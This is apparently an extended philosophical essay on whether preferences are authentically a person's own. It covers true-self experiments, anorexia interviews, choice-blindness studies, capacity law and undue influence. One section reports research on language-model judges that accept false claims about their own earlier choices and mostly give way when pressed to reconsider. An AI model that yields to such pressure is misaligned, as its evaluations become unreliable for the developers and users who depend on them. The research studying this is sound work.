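Asking Nadia for her reasons would help less than asking Joan for hers. Garnett warns that deference can be hidden, and that the person deferred to may supply the reasons used to justify it. An AI adviser can give reasons for each recommendation, so Nadia could always answer fluently. It would be more informative to see whether she ever rejects a recommendation because its reasons are weak. But if the adviser is usually right, someone with excellent judgement would also agree with it nearly every time. Only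 the adviser's mistakes, which may be few, would distinguish her from someone who no longer judges at all.

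## Authenticity and autonomy as two separate grounds of authority

Nadia's AI adviser might lead her to a job, friends and a family that suit her very well. Her preference for this life would then be authentic, since it fits what matters to her, even though she had almost stopped choosing for herself. Another person could make every choice herself and end up with aims unrelated to what she cares about. Philosophers disagree about whether authenticity is only a part of autonomy or gives a preference some authority by itself.

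### Each without the other

Irene, the retired teacher with dementia, has an authentic preference but lacks the capacity to govern herself. If caring does not require reflection, as Jaworska argues, her fondness for the cat is her own, but she can no longer make plans around it or weigh it against other things she wants.

Paul, a retired surveyor, is in the opposite position. He thinks a sensible person should have a project, so he writes ten respectable ones on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and starts learning Latvian. He studies for two hours every morning, chooses his textbooks well and would stop if his eyesight suffered. Nobody has pressured him. But he has no interest in Latvia or in languages, and he would have studied the history of canals just as dutifully. He cares about having a project, which explains why he wants to do something, but his preference for Latvian in particular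 expresses nothing about him.

Whether Paul's aim is inauthentic depends on how much authenticity requires. He would pass Christman's test, since he does not feel alienated from Latvian, but he would fail a test that requires the aim to reflect something he cares about. Real cases are less clear than his. The woman who decides to give up her child for adoption and cannot recognise herself in the decision may be acting out of love for the child, in which case the decision expresses one thing she cares about and violates another.

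### One claim or two

Christman treats authenticity as part of autonomy, so a value that fails either his competence conditions or his authenticity conditions is not autonomous.

The case of the hypnotised woman is a good argument for requiring both competence and authenticity. She might reason about money as well as anyone and run the rest of her life sensibly. If competence alone entitled people to decide, her bank would have to transfer her savings to the hypnotist. Christman can say the bank has no such duty, because the wish is not authentically hers.

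People sometimes have a right to decide even when a preference is alien to them. Suppose Paul refuses a hearing aid because he can't bear to spend money on himself. He understands what he is missing, and he recognises his father's meanness in the refusal and hates it. His doctor can urge him to think again but may not fit the aid against his will. Christman could say that the doctor owes this respect to Paul as a generally autonomous person, not to his refusal. That is plausible, but it implies that a competent person's right to decide does not depend on the authenticity of each preference.

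Combining authenticity and autonomy into a single ground also means that Irene's fondness for the cat has no authority, because she lacks competence. Yet her carers would seem to wrong her if they secretly drugged her to get rid of that fondness.

The alternative is that competence gives people a claim to decide, and authenticity gives them a claim to have others protect what matters to them. On this view, the hypnotised woman's bank should delay the transfer and tell her how she came to want it. If she cannot understand the reasons against the transfer, she lacks competence on this matter, however sensible she is about others. If she can, and still wants to pay, the bank may have to let her, though a court could make the hypnotist return the money. Some readers will think this protects her too little.

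The two claims place different demands on other people. The claim to decide mostly requires them not to interfere. Paul's friends are free to think that his Latvian is pointless, but they may not hide his books, and they have no duty to help him with the verbs. The claim also covers mistakes. Even if a daughter knows exactly which flat would make her competent mother happiest, she has no right to sign the lease for her.

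The claim to protection can require more effort from others while giving the person less control. If Irene's cat falls ill, somebody has to take it to the vet, so staff who merely leave her alone have failed her. But if she is cross with the cat one afternoon and demands that they get rid of it, they would do better to wait. Protecting what matters to her can mean refusing her requests, whereas nobody may refuse Paul's request to cancel his course.

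Most adults have both claims. This would explain why it seems worse to stop a devoted pianist from playing than to stop Paul from learning Latvian, although both have a right to carry on.

### Discovering a self or creating one

Philosophers of authenticity disagree about whether people discover or create who they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Kant, who wanted people to think for themselves and expected them to arrive at principles everyone could share, with the Romantics and existentialists, who wanted each person to be her own person and expected no such agreement. Martin Heidegger held that an inner call of conscience summons people away from following the crowd.

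Suppose the lawyer who went into law to please his father leaves at fifty to paint. If the self is something we discover, he has learned something that was true of him all along. This explains how he could have been wrong about himself for thirty years, but it also means that his school friend might have known before he did. Friedman objected that Frankfurt's hierarchy assumes an uncaused "true self" at the top. A discovery theory need not assume this, since a person can discover their temperament and attachments even though these have causes.

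If people create themselves, the lawyer becomes a painter by committing himself to painting, and he might have become a gardener and felt just as much himself. Meyers similarly thinks the authentic self emerges as people exercise their skills. But people often find that they have committed themselves to the wrong thing, as Paul may well find with Latvian, and this would be impossible if commitment were enough.

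Mill's account allows for both. He wrote that a person's own desires express a nature "developed and modified by his own culture". The lawyer could not have made himself a painter if colour had bored him, but his eye for colour did not guarantee that he would paint.

If authenticity required deliberate self-creation, Irene could not have it, and it would hardly ever give a claim to anyone who lacked autonomy. The view that authenticity and autonomy ground separate claims therefore depends on some of what matters to a person already existing, so that others can look for it. Psychologists have studied what people do when they look for it.

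### The experiments on the true self

In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments on which changes people think reveal someone's true self. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of them with 803 Americans. The originals had 130 and 201 participants.

In one experiment, each participant read twelve short descriptions of people who had changed. Four had changed for the better, four for the worse, and four in a neutral way, such as switching to a different kind of computer. Some participants, for example, read about a person who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, while others read about the opposite change. Participants then said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or others, or from neither.

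On average, Lee and Feldman's participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. They also rated, on a nine-point scale, how true the person was now being to the deepest part of himself. Good changes averaged 6.81, bad changes 5.23 and neutral changes 5.74.

The other experiment tested whether these judgements depend on the values of the person judging. Some changes moved towards conservative values, such as from atheism to religion, and others towards liberal ones, such as from sexism to egalitarianism. Participants rated how far each change came from the emergence of a true self.

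| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The political effect was much larger than in the original experiment. The liberal changes included a shift from greed to generosity, which most conservatives presumably welcome, so the experiment may understate how much people's own values matter.

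Newman and his colleagues also described a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with men. Liberals were more likely to see the desire as part of his true self, and conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way.

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, tested whether the pattern holds outside the United States. They gave the twelve descriptions to 133 Americans, 266 Colombians, 170 Singaporeans and 143 Russians, translating them into Spanish and Russian. In all four countries, participants were more likely to attribute good changes to the true self than bad or neutral ones. However, the researchers recruited the non-American participants at universities and excluded 68 of the Singaporeans for failing an attention check. Strohminger, in *'True self' Journal Club*, reports that several commentators on her work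 with Newman and Knobe had questioned whether the idea applies across cultures. The results from De Freitas and colleagues only partly answer them, because they add only students from three more countries.

The same researchers also tested whether only optimists think this way by giving 280 Americans a questionnaire that measures distrust of other people. More distrustful participants were more likely to predict that a reformed person would go back to behaving badly, but no less likely to attribute the reform to his true self. Even the most distrustful attributed improvements to the true self more than deteriorations, with ratings of 5.92 and 4.10 out of nine.

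### What the experiments do to the criterion

When the student's friend says that the beauty treatments are "not really you", she may be expressing disapproval without realising it. Readers may be doing the same when they react to Huck, JoJo and the Deferential Wife, and philosophers use those reactions as evidence for their theories.

One reading is that people are biased judges of something real, just as teachers who give higher marks for neat handwriting are biased even though some essays are better than others. On this reading, a preference can fit a person or not, whatever anyone thinks of it, and observers need a better way to tell.

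A more damaging reading is that the idea of a true self already includes goodness, so the participants were using it correctly. De Freitas and colleagues report that people who read about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others took the good laws to reflect its true essence. If the idea works this way for people too, we have to decide whether a preference is good before we can call it authentic. Saying the student's wish is not really hers would then add nothing to saying it is bad for her or wrong, and it could not justify giving the wish less authority.

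The results do not establish the second reading. Participants knew only that the people described had changed and differed from the participants in almost every way. They had no information about what these people had felt or for how long, so they had little to go on except their own values. Approval also explains only part of the pattern. Participants attributed about half of the bad changes to the true self, and in the case of a boss, they did so more often when he changed for the worse (233 of 395) than when he changed for the better (180 of 408).

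A carer who has watched Irene for two years has much better evidence than this, but could still make the same mistake. Suppose that since her dementia began, Irene has grown fond of the cat and has also come to love gambling and rude jokes, neither of which she would have tolerated before. Her family says the cat has brought out her gentle side and the gambling is a symptom of the dementia. But both preferences may be equally stable and important to her. If her family protects only her fondness for the cat, they are protecting what they like about her. They should apply the same standard to both by asking how she reacts when each is taken away.

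The experiments are less of a problem for theories that rely on the person's own attitude. If an addict rejects his craving because he thinks it bad, Frankfurt and Christman would say that his rejection helps make the craving alien to him, while an observer's disapproval does not. But people may also judge themselves generously, since Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves as better than the average person's.

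### Patients who ask whether an illness is part of them

Tony Hope, Jacinta Tan, Anne Stewart and Ray Fitzpatrick interviewed twenty-nine women with anorexia nervosa about living with the illness. According to *Anorexia, Authenticity, and the Expert Perspective* (2011), questions of authenticity came up repeatedly. According to a press summary that TherapyToronto reposted, the researchers had not asked about authenticity, yet almost all the women spoke of an authentic self. Many saw the illness as separate from that self, and some described a power struggle between the two.

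*A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* quotes several of the interviews. One passage describes the illness as like a second voice, with one part frightened of food and another that wants to get on without the fear. In another, the speaker doesn't want treatment, but a small voice deep down does. In a third, the speaker thinks the illness has made her meaner. She seems to reason as the experiments would predict, by attributing to the illness what she dislikes in herself, though she also remembers what she was like before.

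Patients disagree about whether a disorder is part of their authentic self. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* lists five positions that Alexandre Erler and Hope found among people with mental disorders. Some think only the well self is authentic, and some think traits produced by medication are not. Others see the disorder as part of a single self, while a fourth group believe they have two equally authentic selves. A fifth group thinks only a better life matters, not authenticity. *Key-in-session identity negotiations in a first line treatment for adult anorexia nervosa* found similar differences in recordings of therapy. One patient spoke of being "possessed", while two others resisted the idea that the disorder was separate from them.

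Hope and his colleagues found it encouraging that many women saw the illness as separate from themselves. They also asked whether it could be ethical to override an inauthentic choice, and suggested that respecting a sufferer need not mean simply going along with her. This cautious conclusion fits the woman who says a small voice in her wants treatment. If a nurse encourages her to eat when she refuses, the nurse is supporting something the woman herself wants.

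*Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* sets out an earlier, more general argument by Tan and her colleagues about "pathological values". The patient values thinness so highly because of the disorder, and would probably value it less if she recovered, so the value belongs to the illness and not to her. A refusal of treatment based on that value may therefore not be competent.

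A value can be a person's own even if illness caused it, as Irene's fondness for the cat is. It can be their own even if it would probably disappear on recovery, since people also fall out of love. A stronger reason to doubt that a value is the patient's own is that anorexia often conflicts with nearly everything else the patient cares about, whereas Irene's fondness for the cat does not. But this reason does not apply to every patient, and it is weakest for those who have been ill so long that they have built their lives around the illness. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* also reports the objection that clinicians argue in a circle if they infer from the diagnosis alone that a patient cannot decide.

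The authenticity of a wish and the ability to decide are separate questions. A woman who wants to be rid of her anorexia has a claim that her clinicians protect that wish, even on days when she refuses a meal. This does not show that she is unable to decide about the meal; clinicians assess that ability separately. A woman who regards anorexia as part of herself may be right about that and still be too ill to decide. Her clinicians would then have to consider everything that matters to her, and according to *The ability to value*, someone may prize thinness very highly and also not want to die.

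## How far people can tell which preferences are their own

Hope and his colleagues asked the women with anorexia which wishes they regarded as their own. In ordinary life too, we usually take an adult's word for what she wants. If a guest says she wants to go home, it would be odd to ask her for evidence, and odder to tell her that she wants to stay. Philosophers call the special standing of such self-reports first-person authority, and they disagree about where it comes from.

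### Observing a preference and making up one's mind

One explanation for why we believe people about their own wishes, the observation view, is that they observe their own minds better than anyone else can. A woman is present for all her thoughts and feelings, while her friends see only some of her behaviour. On this view, we believe her for the same reason we believe a villager about the village.

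The philosopher Richard Moran argues that people often know what they want by making up their minds. A man asked whether he wants to go to the coast on Saturday normally thinks about the coast, the weather and the drive, and then decides, rather than searching his mind for a desire to report. His answer is partly a decision, so it helps make it true that he wants to go. A patient may instead accept, on her therapist's evidence, that she resents her brother, while seeing nothing to resent. She may be right, but she knows about her resentment much as she would know about someone else's.

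The two explanations have different implications when people misread themselves, as they often do. A man may be sure that he wants a quiet holiday and be bored by the second day, and Hardy's Jude mistook his love for friendship. On the observation view, every such mistake weakens a person's authority, and a friend who predicts him better ought to replace him as the authority on what he wants. But a wife of forty years may know better than her husband which dish he will enjoy, and the waiter still takes the order from him. Moran's view explains this, because the waiter wants a decision, and the husband's poor record of predicting his own tastes doesn't enable anyone else to make his decisions.

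A defender of the observation view could reply that the waiter is only respecting the husband's right to choose his dinner. That is probably true, but a defender who says so concedes that this right does not depend on how well the husband observes himself. Moran's view has limits too, since people cannot gain or lose every desire by making up their minds. A smoker may sincerely say that she wants to quit and still crave cigarettes. Her statement settles where she stands on smoking, but not how strong her cravings will be.

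### Knowing what one wants and knowing why

Even if people have authority over what they want, they may have much less over why they want it. "Why do you want that?" can be a request for the reasons a person sees for wanting something, or for the causes that led her to want it. If the student says she wants the treatments because they make her feel confident, she is giving a reason, and she has roughly as much authority over that as over the wish. But she can't decide whether she would have the wish if she had never seen a fashion magazine. That is a fact about her past, which an older sister may know better than she does.

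A person's authority over whether a wish is her own depends on which test is correct. Frankfurt's test is whether she wants the wish to move her, which is another question about what she wants. On Christman's test, she has authority over how she responds to the wish's history, but not over what that history was. Jaworska's test concerns a pattern of emotions over time, which other people may notice before she does.

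Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose as they do. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the right almost four times as often as the pair on the left, but nobody mentioned its position, and they cited differences between the stockings that did not exist. This shows that the group was mistaken about its reasons, without identifying which people were mistaken. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden then devised a way to detect such mistakes in individuals. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

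### The swapped photographs and survey answers

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at once in only 46 of these 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who said later that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no overall difference. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

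People who had not noticed the swap explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so they cannot have been describing their actual reasons. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving invented reasons. Others praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they had kept some trace of the original choice. The researchers raised the possibility that people also confabulate about their real choices. The experiment is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, because people might invent reasons only when someone hands them the wrong photograph.

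Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a nine-point scale. When participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale would now appear to have agreed that they should.

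Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversed answers. Most (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen an end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than the rest.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. The researchers altered people's answers about policies that divided the two main coalitions. They changed nearly seven of each person's twelve answers on average, so that the total favoured the side the person opposed. People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total that contradicted their original position. When asked again how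 they meant to vote, they had moved an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points for people whose answers were not altered.

The researchers conclude that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, but this figure includes people who were undecided from the start. Of those whose answers the researchers altered, 10% switched from one coalition to the other and 19% went from a definite intention to none. That is still a large effect for one short conversation, though nobody checked how these people later voted.

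### Whether the new preferences last

The Lund group also tested whether people come to like what they think they chose. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in which people chose between faces, had their choice swapped for the other face, and then chose again and rated the faces. They tended to favour the face they had originally rejected.

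Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 17% of the swaps at once. Each person then rated every face separately. When people had chosen a face without explaining their choice, they rated it 0.68 standard deviations above the rejected one. The gap was 0.91 when they had explained a real choice and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. Giving reasons therefore seems to have strengthened whichever preference people took to be theirs, although on average they still preferred the face they had really chosen. About two weeks later, 25 of them rated the faces again, and the three gaps were almost equal.

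The shift in voting intentions did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the Swedish survey to the country's 2015 presidential election. Trained magicians secretly altered the answers of 56 people in the street, who noticed 40% of the alterations, and none of those with a preferred candidate abandoned that candidate. Another 3,106 people completed an online version and let 55% of the altered answers stand. Of these people, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a group with unaltered answers, a difference that chance could explain.

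People in Buenos Aires said that they strongly disliked the other party, or that the questions had missed their real beliefs. In Sweden, about half of those who resisted the altered total also cited their ideological identity or their past votes. A person's view on petrol tax therefore seems easier to reverse than the political allegiance that usually goes with it.

The Argentinians were also less confident about altered answers they didn't correct than about their real ones. Rieznik and colleagues infer that people detected the deception unconsciously. But the online survey had moved those altered answers close to the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure anyway.

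### What the critics say

The most serious objection is that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures on a computer, which then showed them the wrong picture eight times in thirty. People mentioned a little over half of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs. By this measure, people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, whether or not they said anything.

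Some of these people thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Most of those who never mentioned a swap said they had knowingly made up reasons for the wrong picture. Grassi and colleagues add that people who are unsure or indifferent may change their minds. They also cite earlier experiments in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps.

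The 65.5% figure combines two very different results. People could later identify 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned when the pictures were varied colour photographs, but only 29% when they were faces like those in the original study. Someone who remembers which picture she liked can also work out afterwards that the other one was a swap, even if she didn't notice at the time. When Taya and colleagues told participants that there had been a tricked group, 81% said they had probably been in it, but the researchers warned that some of these self-reports may have been guesses.

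Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks. In every version, some people probably miss the swap while others notice it and play along, in proportions that depend on the pictures and on how much the choice matters to them. If so, people know what they chose better than the early experiments suggested. This is weaker evidence that their explanations can be trusted, because both groups give equally plausible reasons.

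### The same trick with AI feedback and AI judges

Developers who train AI systems on human ratings usually assume that each rating reflects what the rater prefers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses, as paid raters do. In four of each person's twenty comparisons, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One person, comparing answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, rejected the answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as specific and accurate after the swap.

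Wu used language models to decide whether each written justification mentioned the swap, and counted not mentioning it as not noticing. Grassi and colleagues' objection therefore applies, and Wu reports that 40% of the participants showed some awareness. The experiment also does not show that 91% of ratings are unreliable, because people made their original choices before the swap and might well have chosen the same responses again.

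Wu also tested the effect of unreliable ratings by reversing some of the ratings used to train models that predict human preferences. Reversing about one rating in six halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses in the smaller of two models, and reversing about one in three did so in the larger. The usual measure of accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it could miss the damage.

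Some developers use language models as judges in place of people. Wu asked fifteen models, all older than today's strongest, to choose between responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But each model's first answer was still in the conversation, so it could catch the error by rereading that answer. When the first answer gave only a choice and no reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost always caught the error. Wu also told models correctly what they had chosen and urged them to reconsider. The median rate of giving way across thirteen models was 91.4%.

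*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a language model tended to stick to an earlier answer when researchers presented the answer as its own, but not when they attributed it to another model. The people in Singapore likewise moved towards a face because they believed they had picked it. With a model, though, researchers can control all the information it answers from, and there is no need to assume that a lasting preference lies behind the answer.

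### Taking on a preference that somebody else supplied

Hall and his colleagues considered saying that an opinion is not a real attitude if the person lets someone reverse it. They were reluctant, because this would imply that half of Sweden has no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. A person can also miss a reversal for reasons that have little to do with whether the opinion is her own, such as trusting what is written on the paper more than her memory.

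The experiments do undermine the inference from "she endorses it and can say why" to "it came from her". The woman in the park who defends email surveillance gives sincere and fluent reasons for a position that came from a slip of paper. Yet on Moran's view she may be doing more than misreporting her past, because she thinks about crime, terrorism and privacy and commits herself to an answer. If she kept that answer after learning about the trick, it would be hard to call it only the experimenter's. If she dropped it at once, she was probably defending what she took to be her earlier answer. The researchers told everyone about the trick at the end, so nobody knows how many would have kept their new opinions.

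These results weaken Christman's test the most. The test depends on how a person would respond to an adequate history of her preference, and people can be wrong about how a preference formed even a minute earlier. The test still works if others supply the facts, as the researchers did, but then she is relying on their account.

Frankfurt's test has a different problem. It ignores history, so being wrong about where a preference came from can't make anyone fail it. But the experiments show how easily one person can produce in another something that looks like endorsement, without hypnosis or years of indoctrination. Frankfurt could answer that a preference that fades in two weeks was never wholehearted. That helps with the preferences for faces, but it means that nobody, including the person herself, can tell at the time whether a preference is wholehearted.

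Westlund's requirement of answerability is also harder to apply, because the people in the park answered for positions they had never taken. Someone who checks it by listening for good answers will pass too many people. Tests of responsiveness to reasons have the same weakness if the only evidence is what a person says, but less of it if others can see what she does when the reasons change, as when Ruth turns down the diving job because her partner falls ill.

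This evidence weakens the caring test least, because the test does not rely on people's explanations, and swapping someone's survey answers does not change the worry, relief and effort that make up a care. Some of the evidence even supports the test, since people seem to resist a false record most when it conflicts with a long allegiance. But people can still be wrong about what they care about, and so can observers.

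The experiments have little bearing on tests that require self-respect or exclude certain preferences by their content. One finding does matter to McLeod's requirement of self-trust, because it shows that people who find a false record of their own opinions tend to blame themselves. In the Swedish election study, the people who corrected an answer said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one participant suspected the researchers.

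## What others can check: capacity tests, undue influence and conversation records

If people are often wrong about where their preferences came from, somebody else might be better at judging this. Doctors already decide whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, mainly by testing the patient's abilities. Judges decide whether to uphold a gift by examining the relationship between giver and receiver. AI companies have begun to search conversations for signs that a system has displaced a user's own values, but they have only the words in the conversation to go on.

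### Capacity in the clinic and in English law

Clinicians assessing whether a patient has the capacity to make a particular decision commonly look for four abilities, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum did much to define. The patient must understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason with it and express a choice. A man may understand that untreated gangrene can kill but fail to appreciate that he is in danger, because he does not believe his own black toes are gangrenous.

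Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. If a minute after the nurse explains her insulin Irene cannot say what it is for, she lacks the capacity to refuse it. The nurse would still accept her choice of soup or fish.

Two assessors who hear a patient repeat the facts in her own words will probably agree about whether she understands them. They are more likely to disagree about whether she appreciates that the facts apply to her. A patient who says "I know people die of this, but I don't think I will" may fail to appreciate her illness or may only be hopeful. Structured interviews, like the one Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague published in 1997, reduce such disagreements by giving every assessor the same questions and scoring rules. But that interview has no pass mark, so clinicians who give a patient identical scores can still disagree about whether she has capacity.

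In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires assessors to presume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and to take all practicable steps to help her decide. They must not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity under the Act only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain prevents her from understanding, retaining or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating her decision.

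Under the rule about unwise decisions, a doctor cannot conclude that a patient lacks capacity just because no sensible person would refuse the treatment. A strange decision may prompt an assessment but cannot settle it. People with capacity may therefore make eccentric choices without anyone having to find out whether those choices are authentically theirs. The beauty-conscious student clearly has capacity, and the physician's wife who wrongly believes that she is mentally unstable probably does too, since her mind is not impaired.

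Once a person lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests, and the Act requires them to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The Act thus separates the claim to decide from the claim to protection, and Irene's carers must take her fondness for the cat into account.

An older test for wills comes closer to checking whether a preference is someone's own. Chantler (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Assessing Mental Capacity*, explains that the Act's test governs most legal decisions, but that lawyers may also need to apply the common law to wills. The leading case, *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), requires among other things that no disorder of the mind has poisoned the affections of the person making the will. A father who cuts his daughter out of his will because of a delusion that she is stealing from him could fail this test even if he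 knows what a will is and what he owns. Even under this test, courts examine the source of a preference only when a disorder may explain it.

### Undue influence

English courts can also set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained through undue influence over another. A claimant may prove the pressure directly. More often she shows that she trusted the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation, perhaps because the gift was too large to be explained by ordinary affection. The other party then has to show that she acted freely, for example by proving that she had independent advice. In some relationships, such as that between a religious adviser and a follower, the courts presume the trust.

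Mary Allcard, the plaintiff in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), was much like the monk who vows obedience. She joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave the superior most of what she owned. A rule of the order forbade the sisters to consult outsiders without the superior's permission. She left after some years and later sued to recover what remained of her gifts. The Court of Appeal thought she would have been entitled to recover it because of the superior's influence, but the majority held that she had waited too long.

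Without deciding whether her vocation had been authentic, the judges could rely on facts that outsiders could establish: the superior's authority, the rule against outside advice and the size of the gifts. A ruling in her favour would not have overridden her wishes, because she was asking for the money herself and could have given it away again once she had it back.

This approach has two weaknesses. The hypnotised woman who is delighted to have handed over her savings will never sue, so the law gives the least help to people who were influenced most completely. The presumption can also defeat a wish that was entirely the giver's own. An old man might give his house to his nurse out of gratitude, without taking advice, and after his death she may be unable to prove that he acted freely.

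An AI adviser fits part of this pattern. If Nadia trusts her adviser and it steers her towards a product that earns the adviser's developer a commission, a court could ask for an explanation without examining her mind. But much of what the adviser influences involves no suspicious transaction. For example, nobody obviously profits if it persuades her to have a second child.

### Ahlin's argument from testability

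Some bioethicists have proposed that a patient's consent or refusal should be valid only if it is authentic. Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, argues against this with the case of Anna, a young ballet dancer who loves her work more than anything else. Without minor surgery on her injured leg, she risks an amputation that would end her career. She understands this, reasons clearly and appreciates her situation, and she has no disorder and is under no pressure, but she refuses the surgery. Her doctor thinks the refusal is out of character and wonders whether it is really Anna's.

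Ahlin accepts for the sake of argument that a patient's preference might not be authentic, but objects that nobody could reliably tell. He sorts procedural theories of authenticity by the facts they rely on and argues that none gives the doctor a usable test.

- **The person's attitude to the desire.** Theories like Frankfurt's and Dworkin's ask whether Anna endorses her desire, or would endorse it if she knew why she had it. If that state of knowledge is hypothetical, the doctor has nothing to observe. If it is real, she must establish that Anna has reached it and that genuine endorsement is taking place, which Ahlin thinks would require brain imaging and psychological knowledge that do not exist.
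- **The origin of the desire.** On Elster's view, causes that work behind a person's back make a desire inauthentic. The doctor would have to find out when the desire formed and whether Anna controlled the process. That might be possible in principle, but it would take deep psychological analysis, research into Anna's past and interviews with people who knew her then. She would also have to consent to the investigation.
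- **The fit between the desire and the rest of the person.** Ahlin puts Christman's later theory here, because it asks whether a trait fits an acceptable story of the person's life. The doctor could never complete a list of Anna's desires. Even with a full list, a mismatch would not reveal which desire was the false one, since the inauthentic part of Anna might be her devotion to ballet. When a woman surprises everyone by saying that she is gay, the surprise does not make her desire inauthentic.

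The argument about mismatch is the strongest, because collecting more facts would not remove the problem. The argument about hypothetical attitudes seems hasty. We often test claims about what would happen, and a doctor who discovered what caused Anna's refusal could tell her and see whether she still stands by it. Her response would be fallible evidence. As the lawyer's case and the choice-blindness experiments showed, her answer might depend on who told her, and her explanation might be sincere but false. But capacity assessments are fallible too, and doctors still use them. Ahlin needs to show that judging authenticity is much less reliable than judging appreciation, and he argues this in principle, without comparing actual assessors.

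He also limits his conclusion to procedural theories and allows that substantive ones might succeed. Substantive theories would be easier to apply in one respect, since anyone can see that a man wants to be a slave, but the assessor would be applying her own view of which wishes are acceptable.

### Replies to the argument

*Authenticity and the argument from testability* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of reply. A top-down reply tries to show that some existing conception of authenticity can be put into practice. The article takes a bottom-up approach. Ahlin had mentioned this general kind of approach, which starts with what people can reliably detect about desires and builds a theory of authenticity from there.

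Ahlin, now publishing as Ahlin Marceta, later asked the more modest question of when a person is justified in judging that someone else's desire is inauthentic. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* (Ahlin Marceta, 2020) summarises his answer. The desire must deviate to some degree from the identity the person has developed over time, and its causes must be to some degree alien to how she normally is. He applies this only to people whose medical condition may lead them to harm themselves or others.

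The clearest example is a forty-year-old man who suddenly developed a sexual interest in children, which he did not want and tried to overcome. His doctors found a brain tumour. The desires disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and returned when it grew back. Anna's case differs because nobody knows the cause of her refusal. The refusal does not fit with anything else about her and may be inauthentic, but her doctor is not justified in calling it that.

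This is a sensible standard for a doctor, but it covers little of what worries the student's friend. The student, like JoJo, has no tumour, and Ahlin Marceta lists indoctrinated desires among six kinds of case that the theory cannot resolve. *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* adds that judging how far a desire is alien to the person will always take deliberation, so two conscientious doctors could still disagree.

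Another of his unresolved cases is a patient with borderline personality disorder who asks for forced medication because she cannot go through psychotherapy without it, then minutes later refuses it because it clouds her thinking. Some people would settle this with a Ulysses contract, in which a patient agrees in advance that others may treat her despite a later refusal. One argument for these contracts is that they express the patient's authentic desires. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that it is difficult to know what those desires are. An assistant that has to choose between Alice's two instructions about fast food faces the same difficulty, and assuming that the earlier one is authentic would beg the question.

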